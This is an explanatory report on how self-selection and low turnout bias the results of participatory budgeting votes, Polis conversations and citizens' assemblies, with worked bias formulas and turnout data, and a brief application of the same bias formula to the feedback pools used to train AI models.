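# Low turnout and self-selection in participatory budgeting, Polis and citizens' assemblies, and in the feedback used to train AI

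## What is self-selection, and when does low participation distort a result?

Self-selection happens when people decide for themselves whether to take part in a vote, a survey or a consultation. Those who take part may differ from those who don't, so a result based on their answers may not reflect what the whole population thinks. Survey researchers have long faced this problem when people refuse to take part or don't answer calls. City governments face it too, because many now let whichever residents turn up make all or part of a decision. Three of the best-known ways of doing this are participatory budgeting, the opinion-mapping software Polis, and citizens' assemblies, and residents come to take part in each in a different way.

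Participatory budgeting lets residents propose projects and vote on which ones a public body should fund from a fixed part of its budget. It began in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, in 1989. According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026), more than 7,000 jurisdictions now use it, from Greensboro, North Carolina, which sets aside about $100,000 per city district, to Paris, which set aside roughly 75 million euros in 2023. Typically, a smaller group meets to refine the proposals before the wider population votes. Anyone eligible may vote, but nobody has to. Self-selection therefore happens twice, first among the people who work on proposals and then among those who vote on the shortlist.

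Polis is open-source software for collecting opinions from large numbers of people. An organiser poses a question, and participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, which appear one at a time in a partly random order. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, who made the software, explain in *Polis* (2021) that it uses participants' votes to place them on a two-dimensional map, sort them into two to five opinion groups, and pick out statements that all the groups tend to accept. Usually anyone with the link can join. When organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether Uber should operate there, they invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, posted on social media and paid for Facebook advertisements. Nearly 2,000 people took part.

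In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen to a couple of hundred residents spend several days hearing evidence on a public question and then make recommendations. One in Ireland recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, which voters did by referendum in 2018. According to a guide published by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, organisers invite between 2,000 and 30,000 people at random, by post, phone or email. Those who accept form a pool, and a second lottery draws the assembly's members from it. This lottery is subject to quotas, which set a minimum and a maximum number of seats for people with a given trait, such as an age band or a level of education. Self-selection occurs when the people invited decide whether to accept.

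### When low participation matters

The participation rate is the share of people eligible or invited to take part who did so. A low rate alone is weak evidence that a result is distorted. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), a review of American survey practice, cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the rate of nonresponse and the size of the bias. It also describes a test in which the Pew Research Center compared its usual five-day survey, which had a response rate of 25%, with a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The two gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

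That is only partly reassuring for a city, because the researchers in those surveys chose whom to approach, and the people they approached had no particular stake in the answer. In an open vote on a skate park, the organisers don't choose whom to approach, and skaters have a stake in the result. Still, the reason the response rate predicts bias so poorly also applies to open votes.

Give every resident a number p, the chance that he or she takes part, and a number y, his or her opinion, which is 1 for support and 0 for opposition. Then, to a close approximation,

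bias of the participants' average = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

where Cov(p, y), the covariance, is positive if supporters are likelier to take part than opponents, negative if they are less likely, and zero if taking part has nothing to do with opinion. The derivation is short. Each resident counts among the participants in proportion to p, so the participants' average comes out at mean(p × y) / mean(p). Subtract the true average, mean(y), put everything over mean(p), and the numerator is mean(p × y) − mean(p) × mean(y), which is the definition of the covariance. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the expression to the statistician Bethlehem and add a caution that matters a good deal in practice: the covariance is hard to estimate, precisely because the people who stay away do not reveal their y.

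Suppose a city of 100,000 residents is split 50–50 on a project, and 4% of supporters and 2% of opponents vote. The result is 2,000 votes in favour and 1,000 against, or 66.7% support. In the formula, mean(p) is 0.03 and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the error is 0.005 / 0.03, or 16.7 points. If turnout were ten times higher, at 40% and 20%, the covariance and the mean would both grow tenfold and the error would still be 16.7 points.

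| Supporters taking part | Opponents taking part | Participants | Support among participants | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 3,000 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 40% | 20% | 30,000 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 4% | 3.8% | 3,900 | 51.3% | 1.3 points |
| 8% | 3% | 5,500 | 72.7% | 22.7 points |

The distortion depends on the ratio between the two rates. Rates of 4% and 3.8% give nearly the right answer despite very low turnout. With rates of 8% and 3%, turnout is almost double that of the original case but the result is worse, which can happen when a recruitment drive mostly reaches people who were already keen. The National Research Council warns that extraordinary efforts to secure responses may increase the bias of some estimates.

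The participation rate does limit how far a result can be distorted. If 90% of this evenly split city votes, the worst case is that every supporter votes and only four in five opponents do, which gives 55.6% support. At 3%, all 3,000 voters could be supporters. Low participation therefore makes a large bias possible, but whether one occurs depends on why people took part.

AI developers collect ratings, comparisons and comments to train or steer their models, and the people who supply them make up a model's feedback pool. The same formula applies here, with p as the chance that someone ends up in that pool and y as the judgement they would give about a model's answer. Any correlation between p and y shifts the average that the developer trains on.

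### Why a large open sample can be worse than a small random one

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the error in a way that brings out the role of size:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that took part, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how divided people are and equals 0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and holding the opinion, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The identity is exact and needs no statistical assumptions because it uses who took part rather than each person's probability of taking part. It does require that people report their opinions truthfully.

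For the city with 3,000 voters, the error is 0.0586 × 5.69 × 0.5 = 0.167, the same 16.7 points. The middle term shrinks as f grows, so higher turnout reduces the error if ρ stays the same. But when turnout in the two groups rises to 40% and 20%, the middle term falls from 5.69 to 1.53 while ρ rises from 0.059 to 0.218, and the error stays at 16.7 points.

Meng also converts errors into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would miss by as much on average. On an evenly split question, a random sample of n people typically misses by about 0.5/√n, so a miss of 16.7 points corresponds to n = 9. The 3,000 votes and the 30,000 votes are therefore each as good a guide to what the city thinks as nine residents picked by lottery, provided that all nine answer. A random sample of 100 would land within 10 points of the truth about 95 times in 100.

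The usual margin of error doesn't account for self-selection, so a larger sample can make a biased result look more reliable. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." An analyst who treated the 3,000 voters as a random sample would report 66.7% plus or minus 1.7 points. With 30,000 voters and the same self-selection, the margin would shrink to 0.5 points, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

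Very small correlations are enough to do this when the population is large. From a big survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, polls reaching 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation on the 2024 edition of the survey, whose designers had matched its 60,000 respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. For estimating Trump's share, its 4,222 Texans were about as accurate as a random sample of 19. Part of that loss of accuracy comes from counting people who never voted, but a correlation of about −0.003 remained among validated voters.

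*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with official Covid-19 vaccination records. One, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week and by May 2021 overstated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points. Another, which used a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a list of addresses and given internet access if they lacked it, was 4.2 points off. In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10, meaning its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

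*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, disputes this way of scoring surveys. It argues that the correlation picks up every source of error, including how people understood the question, so a rising value need not mean worse selection. It adds that a survey with a poor level estimate may still track trends well. The objection is fair for vaccination surveys but has less force for a budget vote, where the recorded ballot is the thing of interest and misreporting hardly arises.

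A more serious limit of the identity is that nobody can compute ρ from the participants alone, since everyone in the data took part. Meng, Chooi and Bradley's team could compute it only because an election or a government register later provided the true figure. Cities rarely have an equivalent for the opinions of residents who ignored a participatory budget. The organisers of Taiwan's Uber conversation stopped recruiting once they judged that participation at least matched that of an ordinary opinion poll, but having as many participants as a poll does not make the results as accurate. This is a serious problem for any claim about what share of Taiwan's people accept a statement, though it matters little if the aim is to find statements that both kinds of driver can accept.

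### Skewed traits, skewed opinions and bad luck

A skew is a difference between the make-up of the participants and that of the population. It can be demographic, as when older people or graduates are overrepresented, or it can be in opinion. Organisers nearly always measure demographic skew, because they can compare participants with census data, but only skew in opinion enters the bias formula. If retired people vote at three times the rate of everyone else but want the same projects, their higher turnout doesn't bias the result.

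Demographic skew and opinion skew often go together. The Facebook survey under-represented adults without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and these adults were less likely to have had a vaccine, which accounts for some of the overestimate. But opinions can be skewed even when demographics are not. If participants matched the city perfectly on age, sex, income and district, but supporters within each of those groups turned out at twice the rate of opponents, the vote would again come out at 66.7%. The National Research Council describes a similar case, a study in which people who do volunteer work answered surveys at higher rates than those who do not, even within demographic groups. Weighting, which counts some answers more than others after collection, could not remove such a gap using the usual demographic traits. For the same reason, calling a group "representative" tells readers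 little unless they know on which traits it matches the population. Involve's *Representative*, part of a set of standards for citizens' assemblies, recommends selecting members on their attitudes as well as their demographics where that is relevant.

Small panels can also be unrepresentative by chance, without any self-selection. Suppose a fair lottery picked 40 residents from an evenly divided city, and everyone invited accepted. The panel would split 60–40 or wider in a little more than one draw in four. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) raises the possibility that a uniform lottery could exclude a whole group, for example by picking only college graduates from a population where half are graduates. The odds of excluding a group that large are negligible, but a group that makes up 5% of residents has about a 13% chance of getting no seat among 40. With 100 seats,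 that chance drops below 1%.

For the chosen traits, quotas limit the luck of the draw. Organisers also use them to keep a lopsided pool of volunteers from producing a lopsided panel, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) explains. A panel chosen with quotas still cannot serve as an opinion poll. Estimating a proportion to within one point at 99% confidence in a population of more than a million takes a sample of over 16,000, according to DemocracySpot's *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens’ assemblies and similar innovations* (2023), which also argues that stratification alone cannot justify panels of 70 or fewer. Unlike self-selection, chance does not consistently favour one side. If a city ran the same fair lottery for ten assemblies, the accidental majorities would fall on different sides and roughly cancel, but if supporters were more likely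 to accept the invitation, that would push all ten the same way.

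## How many people vote in participatory budgeting, and who are they?

Turnout in participatory budgeting is low almost everywhere, but it varies more than a hundredfold between cities. Almost one in five residents voted in Gdynia, Poland, in 2015. In Miskolc, Hungary, 244 people out of about 148,000 voted in 2024, or about one in 600. The table gives voters as a share of all residents, including children.

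| City and year | Voters | Residents | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdynia 2015 | 47,612 | 244,000 | 19.5% |
| Poznań 2020 | 87,575 | 532,000 | 16.5% |
| Reykjavík 2021 | 18,389 | 133,000 | 13.8% |
| Warsaw 2016 | 172,395 | 1,754,000 | 9.8% |
| Helsinki 2021 | 47,064 | 659,000 | 7.1% |
| Paris 2022 | 142,122 | 2,165,000 | 6.6% |
| Warsaw 2022 | 93,539 | 1,793,000 | 5.2% |
| Brno 2025 | almost 14,000 | about 400,000 | 3.5% |
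| Barcelona 2025 | 48,796 | about 1.7 million | 2.9% |
| New York 2025 | 131,527 | about 8.5 million | 1.5% |
| Madrid 2022 | 36,265 | 3,223,000 | 1.1% |
| Miskolc 2024 | 244 | 148,000 | 0.2% |

Barcelona City Council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025) reports nearly 9,000 more voters in 2025 than in 2021. The New York figure comes from New York City's *3.2 Winning Ideas* and covers The People's Money, a citywide programme that runs alongside the votes held by individual council districts. About 86% of the programme's voters used a paper ballot.

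More money does not reliably bring more voters. Warsaw's participatory budget grew from 51 million to 94 million zloty between 2016 and 2022, while the number of voters fell by 46%. In Paris, both rose, from 40,745 voters and 17.7 million euros in 2014 to 142,122 voters and 82 million euros in 2022.

Turnout can also change sharply from one year to the next. In Brno, the Czech Republic's second city, 20,493 people voted in November 2024, according to *Dame Na Vas* (2024), an article on the local news site Brno Daily. A year later almost 14,000 voted, about a third fewer, according to Brno Daily's *Seven Projects Chosen By The Public In This Year’s Participatory Budget Scheme* (2025). Each of the seven winning projects in 2024 received slightly more than 4,000 positive votes, so a project could win with the support of about 1% of residents.

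### Turnout as a share of whom?

Published turnout percentages are hard to compare because cities and researchers divide the number of voters by different population figures. *Participatory Budgeting in Brno* (Tomášková and Buzková, 2020) puts the city's 2018 turnout at 3.84%. With 14,487 voters, that implies a base of about 377,000 people, but the paper also gives Brno's population as about 400,000, which would make turnout 3.6%.

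Turnout figures also depend on who is eligible to vote. Brno opened its 2017 vote only to residents over 18. *Participatory Budgeting in Europe* (McDonough, 2026) explains that Warsaw and South Dublin, a county on the edge of the Irish capital, set no minimum age and let foreign residents vote. Some American processes let residents vote from the age of 14, whether or not they are citizens. New York opened its 2025 vote to all residents, including "youth and immigrants", according to New York City's *3.0 Voting*. If one resident in seven is too young to vote, a turnout of 6% of residents becomes 7% of eligible residents, which is a small change compared with the gaps in the table.

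Turnout figures can depend more on the area counted than on the ages counted. South Dublin holds its vote in only one of its seven electoral areas each year, so dividing the number of voters by the whole county's population would understate turnout roughly sevenfold.

Turnout in budget votes is well below turnout in elections, whichever of these denominators is used. Doherty, Pavel and colleagues (2023), in *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?*, review earlier studies and report that fewer than 2% of eligible New Yorkers voted in the council districts' budget processes, averaged over six years. About 15% of the city's adults voted in the 2021 mayoral election, a record low. Turnout in Spain and in Chicago's wards is between 1% and 3%. Czech municipalities average about 5%, according to Tomášková and Buzková, and the most successful reach about 12%. The first Czech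 vote, held by the Prague 7 district, drew 66 people.

### Budget voters, election voters and the census

When only 2% of people vote, the voters can differ greatly from the population, and the best-known evidence on how they differ comes from New York. Four council districts ran the city's first participatory budgets in 2011–12, and almost 6,000 people voted, about 1% of residents. *Participatory Budgeting in NYC*, a fact sheet by the Urban Justice Center, a legal advocacy organisation, uses surveys completed by 3,721 of these voters to compare them with people who voted in the 2009 City Council election in the same districts.

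| District and trait | Budget voters | 2009 council voters |
|---|---|---|
| District 8, household income under $10,000 | 22% | 4% |
| District 8, Latino | 48% | 39% |
| District 45, household income under $25,000 | 20% | 7% |
| District 45, Black or African American | 84% | 79% |
| District 32, household income under $25,000 | 9% | 1% |

The differences in race are modest, but those in income are very large. Some of the income gap may come from how the figures were collected. Budget voters stated their own incomes, while the figures for council voters must rest on estimates, because New York's voter registration form doesn't ask about income. The fact sheet also gives no comparison for the fourth district, number 39, which includes some of the wealthier parts of Brooklyn. Still, an estimate would have to be very bad to turn 22% into 4%, and the gap is in the same direction in all three districts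 with a comparison.

Across the four districts, 37% of budget voters had household incomes under $50,000. The median household income there was $53,778 according to the census, so probably only slightly fewer than half of all households were under $50,000. Poorer residents were much better represented than in a council election, but still underrepresented relative to their share of the population.

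Black voters made up 84% of budget voters in District 45 but only 20% across all four districts, so District 45 can have supplied at most about a quarter of the surveyed voters, and the overall figure mostly describes the other three. If whiter districts vote in larger numbers, a process may look more inclusive than an election within each district but less inclusive in total. This may partly explain why Doherty and colleagues, citing three other studies, conclude that non-White residents are no better represented in New York's budget votes than in its elections.

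Elsewhere, findings conflict even when researchers use the same benchmark. Public Agenda, an American research nonprofit, gathered voter surveys from the 2014–15 round, in which more than 70,000 people voted in 46 jurisdictions across the United States and Canada. The journalist Abello, summarising its report, writes that the share of voters from lower-income households matched or exceeded the census figure in most communities, as did the share of Black voters in nearly all. However, Doherty and colleagues review research that found Black and Hispanic residents underrepresented among voters in Chicago. They also note that people who vote on projects tend to be richer, better educated and more likely to own their homes than their neighbours. Both accounts can be right, because a statement about "most communities" counts each community once, however many people voted there. Working out how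 far they disagree would require the totals for each community.

### Surveys of voters are voluntary too

Nearly all these figures come from optional forms, so respondents selected themselves twice, first by voting and then by filling in the form. Among New York's surveyed voters in 2012, 62% were women, and Public Agenda found the same percentage across the 2014–15 processes, some of them in New York. About 62% of New York's budget voters returned the survey. Women's share of all voters could therefore have been anywhere from 38%, if every nonrespondent was a man, to 76%, if every nonrespondent was a woman.

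Those limits are wide, but the likely error is much smaller. For women to have been half of the voters, they would have had to make up only 30% of those who didn't fill in the form. That seems unlikely, so women were probably a majority. The income figures are more doubtful, because people are often reluctant to state their income and that reluctance may vary with income.

Women also made up 64% of those at New York's neighbourhood assemblies and 65% of its budget delegates, the volunteers who turn ideas into proposals. These figures don't show whether women's ideas get funded. *Opening Wide the Gates of Politics*, a study of participatory budgeting, gender and cycling, found that cities' data did not fully show how different people take part at each stage or whose ideas receive funding.

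The people who take part can differ a good deal from one stage to the next. Black residents were 38% of those at New York's assemblies, above their share of the four districts' population, but 20% of voters. Although attending a meeting takes more time than casting a ballot, Doherty and colleagues cite other evidence that people who join the planning and discussion match the eligible population fairly well, while those who only vote are better off. This may be because organisers can recruit for meetings through churches, schools and tenants' groups, whereas anyone with a favourite project can turn up to vote.

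Participants can be fairly old as a group without being especially well off. When Sacramento collected ideas for its pilot, 508 people took part and about 360 answered the demographic questions. Their median age was 52, but 35% of those who gave their household income put it below $25,000, according to the City of Sacramento's *Participatory Budgeting Pilot Idea Collection Participant Demographics*.

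*Who Participates in Participatory Budgeting?* (Benzoni Baláž and Gašparík, 2023) compiles the age, gender, education, economic activity and preferences of everyone who took part in Brno's participatory budgeting from 2017 to 2021. Because the data cover every participant, the results don't depend on who agreed to answer a survey. Some groups had a larger share of the vote than of the city's population. Five years of records also make it possible to tell a lasting skew from one caused by a popular project in a single year.

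### How much more often do graduates vote?

The most striking figures are for education. McDonough reports that, according to an evaluation of Warsaw's fifth participatory budget, people with higher education cast 78% of votes and submitted 88% of projects. How overrepresented they were depends heavily on the share of residents who have higher education.

Graduates cast 78% of the votes in Warsaw. If half of the city's potential voters had higher education, graduates would have cast votes at about 3.5 times the rate of everyone else. If only a third did, the ratio would be about seven. In Brno, Buček, Švarc and colleagues (2022) interviewed 812 adults chosen to match the 2021 census, and 33.6% of them had higher education (*Zkušenosti obyvatel Brna s občanskou participací, 2022*). Warsaw is a capital with many graduates, so the lower ratio is more plausible, but participation would still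 be far from equal.

Proposing a project in Warsaw takes more work than voting, because residents must complete an application and collect signatures from neighbours. This effort may deter people with less time or less practice at filling in forms, which could explain the higher share of graduates among proposers. One participant McDonough interviewed complained about this.

### Who wants to take part?

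Surveys of voters can't show why other people don't take part. Doherty and colleagues therefore asked residents of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, how interested they would be in taking part at each of four stages. They analysed answers from 1,446 people whom a survey company had recruited online to resemble the county's population.

Voting attracted the most interest, with 44% of respondents "very" interested and another 29% "somewhat" interested. Only 24% were very interested in submitting an idea and 19% in joining a committee. Turnout in Chicago wards is 1% to 3%, so stated interest is a poor guide to how many people will vote. Many people may never hear about the vote. Only 37% of respondents in Chicago, where participatory budgeting in the US began, had heard of it.

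Interest rose with education and income. On a four-point scale, people with a four-year degree scored 0.20 to 0.28 points higher than people with only a high-school diploma, holding income and other traits constant. A large difference in income, of two standard deviations, went with a further 0.29 to 0.42 points. These differences are modest, since the standard deviation of the scores is a little over one point.

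A modest difference in average interest can produce a strong skew when very few people vote. For example, interest might follow a bell curve in each of two income groups, with the richer group's average 0.4 standard deviations higher. If only people above some high level of interest voted, and 2% of the poorer group passed that level, about 5% of the richer group would, a ratio of 2.5 to one. This is only a sketch, because real voters also respond to reminders, leaflets and friends with a project on the ballot.

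When Doherty and colleagues held education and income constant, Latino respondents were more interested than White respondents in every stage. Black respondents were more interested in every stage before the vote, but the difference at the voting stage fell just short of statistical significance. Asian American respondents were less interested throughout. The median Black respondent reported a household income of $30,000 to $39,999, compared with $80,000 to $99,999 for the median White respondent. Because incomes differ this much, greater interest at a given income need not lead to higher turnout when a city simply opens the process to everyone.

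Younger people were more interested in submitting ideas and sitting on committees, but age made no measurable difference to interest in voting. Men were more interested than women in those two early stages, which contrasts with the female majorities in New York. Some of the difference may arise because people don't always act on the interest they state.

Residents who thought their neighbourhood was in good shape were more interested, as were those who trusted their neighbours. The researchers had expected more interest from residents who thought their neighbourhood was in bad shape, since they had most to gain. The sample came from people who volunteer for online surveys, and it contained too many graduates (46%, against 40% of the county's adults aged 25 or over) and too few Hispanic residents (16% against 25%). That probably inflates the overall level of interest more than it distorts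 the comparisons between groups. Results may also differ by country. Doherty and colleagues cite a Belgian study by Talukder and Pilet that found more interest among groups that have historically taken part less.

### Warsaw and South Dublin

For a study published by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, McDonough interviewed politicians, officials and residents in Warsaw and Dublin between June and November 2025. Most of those in Warsaw thought the budget was equally open to everyone and could name no barrier linked to income. One politician argued that people with more pressing problems would naturally give it low priority. Officials did recognise that residents in the middle of the age range took part more than younger or older ones. Some also mentioned older people who struggled with the online portal, although paper remains an option.

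Activists in Warsaw complained that a long ballot may run over several web pages and that few voters click past the first, which favours the proposals at the top. Interviewees in every group said that proposals tended to come from highly motivated individuals and already active groups. McDonough hypothesises that officials' lack of interest in approaching particular groups partly explains why the budget hasn't reached further.

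Officials in South Dublin were more inclined to see deprivation as an obstacle to taking part. About 22,000 people have voted there since 2017, on a budget of 300,000 euros a year. According to council staff, members of marginalised groups took part more if they lived in affluent areas with strong community networks than if they lived in poorer areas without them. This agrees with what Doherty and colleagues found about trust and neighbourhood conditions in Cook County. If this pattern holds, low-income people could make up a proportionate share of a city's voters even though very few people from its poorest districts vote.

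Desk research on Ghent, Helsinki and Marseille gives examples of how cities try to widen participation, including random selection, a card game and face-to-face contact. McDonough cautiously concludes that, in general, income and education predict who takes part, and that a budget without deliberate outreach may deepen existing inequalities. The Dublin evidence for this is largely what interviewees reported. McDonough also planned a full set of interviews in Marseille but could not find the eight suitable people needed, and had particular difficulty recruiting participants from marginalised groups. Most of the study's evidence on why poorer residents stay away therefore comes from officials, politicians and people who already take part.

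## Who takes part in Polis conversations, and what does the software do about missing groups?

Organisers of Polis conversations often don't know what share of residents took part or who they were, whereas a city that holds a budget vote can calculate turnout and ask voters about themselves. Most Polis organisers share a link that anyone can open, and the software records votes but not ages or incomes. The evidence on who takes part therefore comes mainly from how organisers shared the link and what people did in the conversation.

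### How people find a conversation

The Uber conversation was part of vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers from g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic programmers, built with the government. Barry, in *vTaiwan* (2016), reports that the process routinely recruited people through Facebook advertisements and stakeholder networks, as it did for Uber. vTaiwan and a sister talk show together heard from an average of about 1,000 people per issue, in a country of 23 million. Many of the advertisements ran on the talk show's Facebook page, and a group of g0v members took part in most of the conversations. The same politically engaged people therefore probably turned up repeatedly, although Barry does not say how many. Small and colleagues report that organisers aimed the Uber advertisements at a mix of places and genders, but give no breakdown of who joined.

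Other organisers have invited a narrower group or recruited a representative sample. In 2018 Aufstehen ("Stand Up"), a new left-wing movement in Germany, asked its early supporters what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 took part. In Britain in 2020, the think tank Demos used "nationally representative sampling" to avoid relying on a self-selecting sample, according to *DEMOS pairs Polis with nationwide representative sampling*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis. The AI company Anthropic later did much the same with about 1,000 American adults to draft rules for a language model.

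Gelauff (2026) collected data from 271 Polis conversations for *It Takes Three to Converse* and analysed 119 of them in detail. The median one had 332 participants, excluding 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters. Governments use Polis regularly. Gelauff lists a national deployment in Finland, a version that Britain's Department for Education ran in 2025–26, an economic recovery project in Hawaii in 2025, and pilots by Dutch ministries and provinces. Ten published Dutch conversations drew between 118 and 1,213 people each. In Austria, five conversations run alongside a national climate assembly in 2022 drew over 5,000 people in total.

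Warren County, Kentucky, had even higher participation for its size. In early 2025 it asked people what they wanted the area around its main city, Bowling Green, to be like in 2050. To draw people in, the local newspaper printed a special edition imagining the future, written partly by high school journalists. According to Innovation Engine's *We Asked. You answered* (2025), the official report by the local consultancy that helped run the project, 7,890 "local residents" cast 1,034,868 votes between 14 February and 17 March. The 2020 census counted about 134,500 people in the county, so participation would be just under 6% of residents, higher than in most of the budget votes in the previous section.

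That percentage counts every participant as a different resident, which nobody checked. According to the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050*, the invitation was open to adults who "live, work, play or stay" in the greater region, so commuters and visitors could join. Polis also recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who clears cookies or doesn't store them can count as several participants, as Gelauff points out.

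### What nobody recorded

Innovation Engine adds that the Bowling Green organisers stored no demographic data. So no one can work out whether the participants were older, richer or better educated than the county's population, or whether they came mostly from a few neighbourhoods, and no one can weight the answers to match the census. The report counts 32 ideas about integrating immigrants and refugees, but no one can tell whether any immigrants or refugees wrote them.

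Anonymity may make residents who are wary of officials more willing to post, and nobody has to create an account. Still, Bowling Green's organisers could have offered an optional form, as New York did to its budget voters. The omission matters more because planners are using the results. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes how staff and Innovation Engine sorted the votes under the headings of the county's new comprehensive plan, and calls the result a "Community Preferences Analysis".

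A simple way to learn about Polis participants is to include statements about personal circumstances among the opinions. The Uber conversation opened with "I have used Uber app/service", "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver". For *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng obtained daily data from the conversation and mapped who agreed with what. On the first official day of voting, the two statements about being a driver were among the least popular. Few drivers seem to have joined by then, although organisers had invited them directly. The opening statements covered people's connection to the taxi trade but not their age, income or education.

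There are hints about those other traits, though no figures. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, writes that Join, a later Taiwanese government platform, included more older and less tech-savvy users than vTaiwan. Small and colleagues found that the full map of opinion groups appeals to some audiences, typically younger, more educated and more used to technology, and puts others off. They suggest a simpler display for the rest. If they are right, an organiser could invite a balanced mix of people and still end up with a skewed mix of participants, because the map puts some of them off.

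Sources disagree about which group was larger by the end of the Uber conversation. Democracy Technologies writes that the anti-Uber group eventually became far larger. Moats and Tseng, working from the platform's records, found that the pro-Uber group appeared to be larger. Their account is better supported.

### Who writes, who votes and who drops out

People who join then choose whether to write a statement, how many statements to vote on, and when to leave. Few write statements. In the Uber conversation, about 100 people, or roughly one participant in 20, submitted the nearly 200 statements. Across the conversations Gelauff studied, 15.8% of participants submitted at least one. Organisers wrote a median of 23 statements before opening and rejected about 45% of everything participants submitted, although a few big conversations raise that figure and the rate in the typical conversation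 was far lower. Moderators of the Uber conversation removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98.

Some participants vote far more than others. At least a quarter of Gelauff's 113,257 participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, which usually lasted about four minutes. The median was 28 votes, and the most active tenth cast 136 or more. That tenth cast at least 1.5 million of the roughly 6.5 million votes, or 23%. In their first sessions, the less active half cast at most about 15% of all the votes.

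People who vote a lot get no extra weight on any single statement, but they vote on many more statements. Each statement therefore has its own set of voters and its own possible bias, and a statement that only persistent people reached may look popular because those people like it. In Bowling Green, the average participant cast 131 votes, and Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) counts about 4,000 unique ideas, so the average person voted on about 3% of them. For the Uber conversation, *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports an average of 10.57 votes per person on 197 statements, while the totals in Moats and Tseng imply about 27. By either count, most participants did not vote on most statements.

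People who join early also miss whatever others write later, unless they return. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reported just over 4,700 participants in Bowling Green about a week before the conversation ended, which means that around 40% joined after that. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, has described conversations in which angry early participants come back after an email alert and propose compromises, and recommends running conversations for longer than a week. Gelauff's data suggest that returning is uncommon. Only 8.5% of participants came back for a second session, though others may have returned and been recorded as new people.

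The software also chooses which statement each person sees next. Its formula favours new statements, statements that divide the groups and statements that people agree with. Gelauff calculates that, other things equal, a statement with ten agree votes and no other votes is 121 times as likely to be shown as one with ten disagree votes. If early participants reject a statement that represents a group whose members mostly join later, those members may never see it. A software error switched off this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026, so the order was random in most of the recent conversations.

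Finally, Polis leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its opinion groups. Small and colleagues call the number "somewhat arbitrary". The reason for having some minimum lies in how the map works. Where a person has not voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on it, so someone with only a few votes lands near the centre whatever he or she thinks. For everyone who passes the minimum, it partly corrects for this by multiplying the person's distance from the centre by

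√(C / C_p)

where C is the number of statements and C_p the number that the person voted on. With 100 statements, somebody who voted on 25 moves twice as far out. According to Gelauff, people who have voted on everything available to them stay in even if that is fewer than seven, and very small conversations are exempt.

In the Uber conversation, the minimum reduced the 1,737 participants that Moats and Tseng count to 1,238, leaving 29% out of the grouping. Those left out cast so few votes that it is hard to tell whether they thought differently from the rest.

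### How group-informed consensus works

Polis does have a safeguard for minorities, which its designers call group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes it as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority". For each statement, the software estimates the chance that a random member of each opinion group would agree:

P = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

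The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they have little effect once many people have. Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the groups, so a statement scores well only if every group tends to agree with it.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement. One group has 900 members, of whom 95% agree, and the other has 100, of whom 20% agree. In total, 875 people (87.5%) agree, so a simple ranking by popularity would put the statement near the top. Its group-informed consensus is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, or 0.195 after adding 1 to each group's agree count and 2 to its vote count. A statement with only 70% support in both groups would score 0.49 and rank well above it.

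The safeguard protects only people who take part. Polis always reports at least two groups, so if the 100 never hear about the conversation, the software will split the other 900 into groups. The table shows the same statement's score in that case and in two cases where only ten of the 100 take part. The scores are based on the majority splitting into two equal groups with the same view of the statement, and they leave out the added 1 and 2.

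| Who takes part | Overall agreement | Agreement by group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 and all 100, as two groups | 87.5% | 95%, 20% | 0.19 |
| Only the 900, split into two groups | 95% | 95%, 95% | 0.90 |
| The 900 and ten others, who form their own group | 94.2% | 95%, 20% | 0.19 |
| The 900 and ten others, who are merged into one of two groups | 94.2% | 95%, 93.4% | 0.89 |

Ten people can stop a statement from counting as common ground as effectively as 100 can, if the software identifies them as a group. This is a strength, because an outreach worker who persuades a handful of people from a neglected community to join may change the outcome. But if nobody from that community joins, a statement that most of its members reject can score very highly as common ground, with no sign that anything is wrong.

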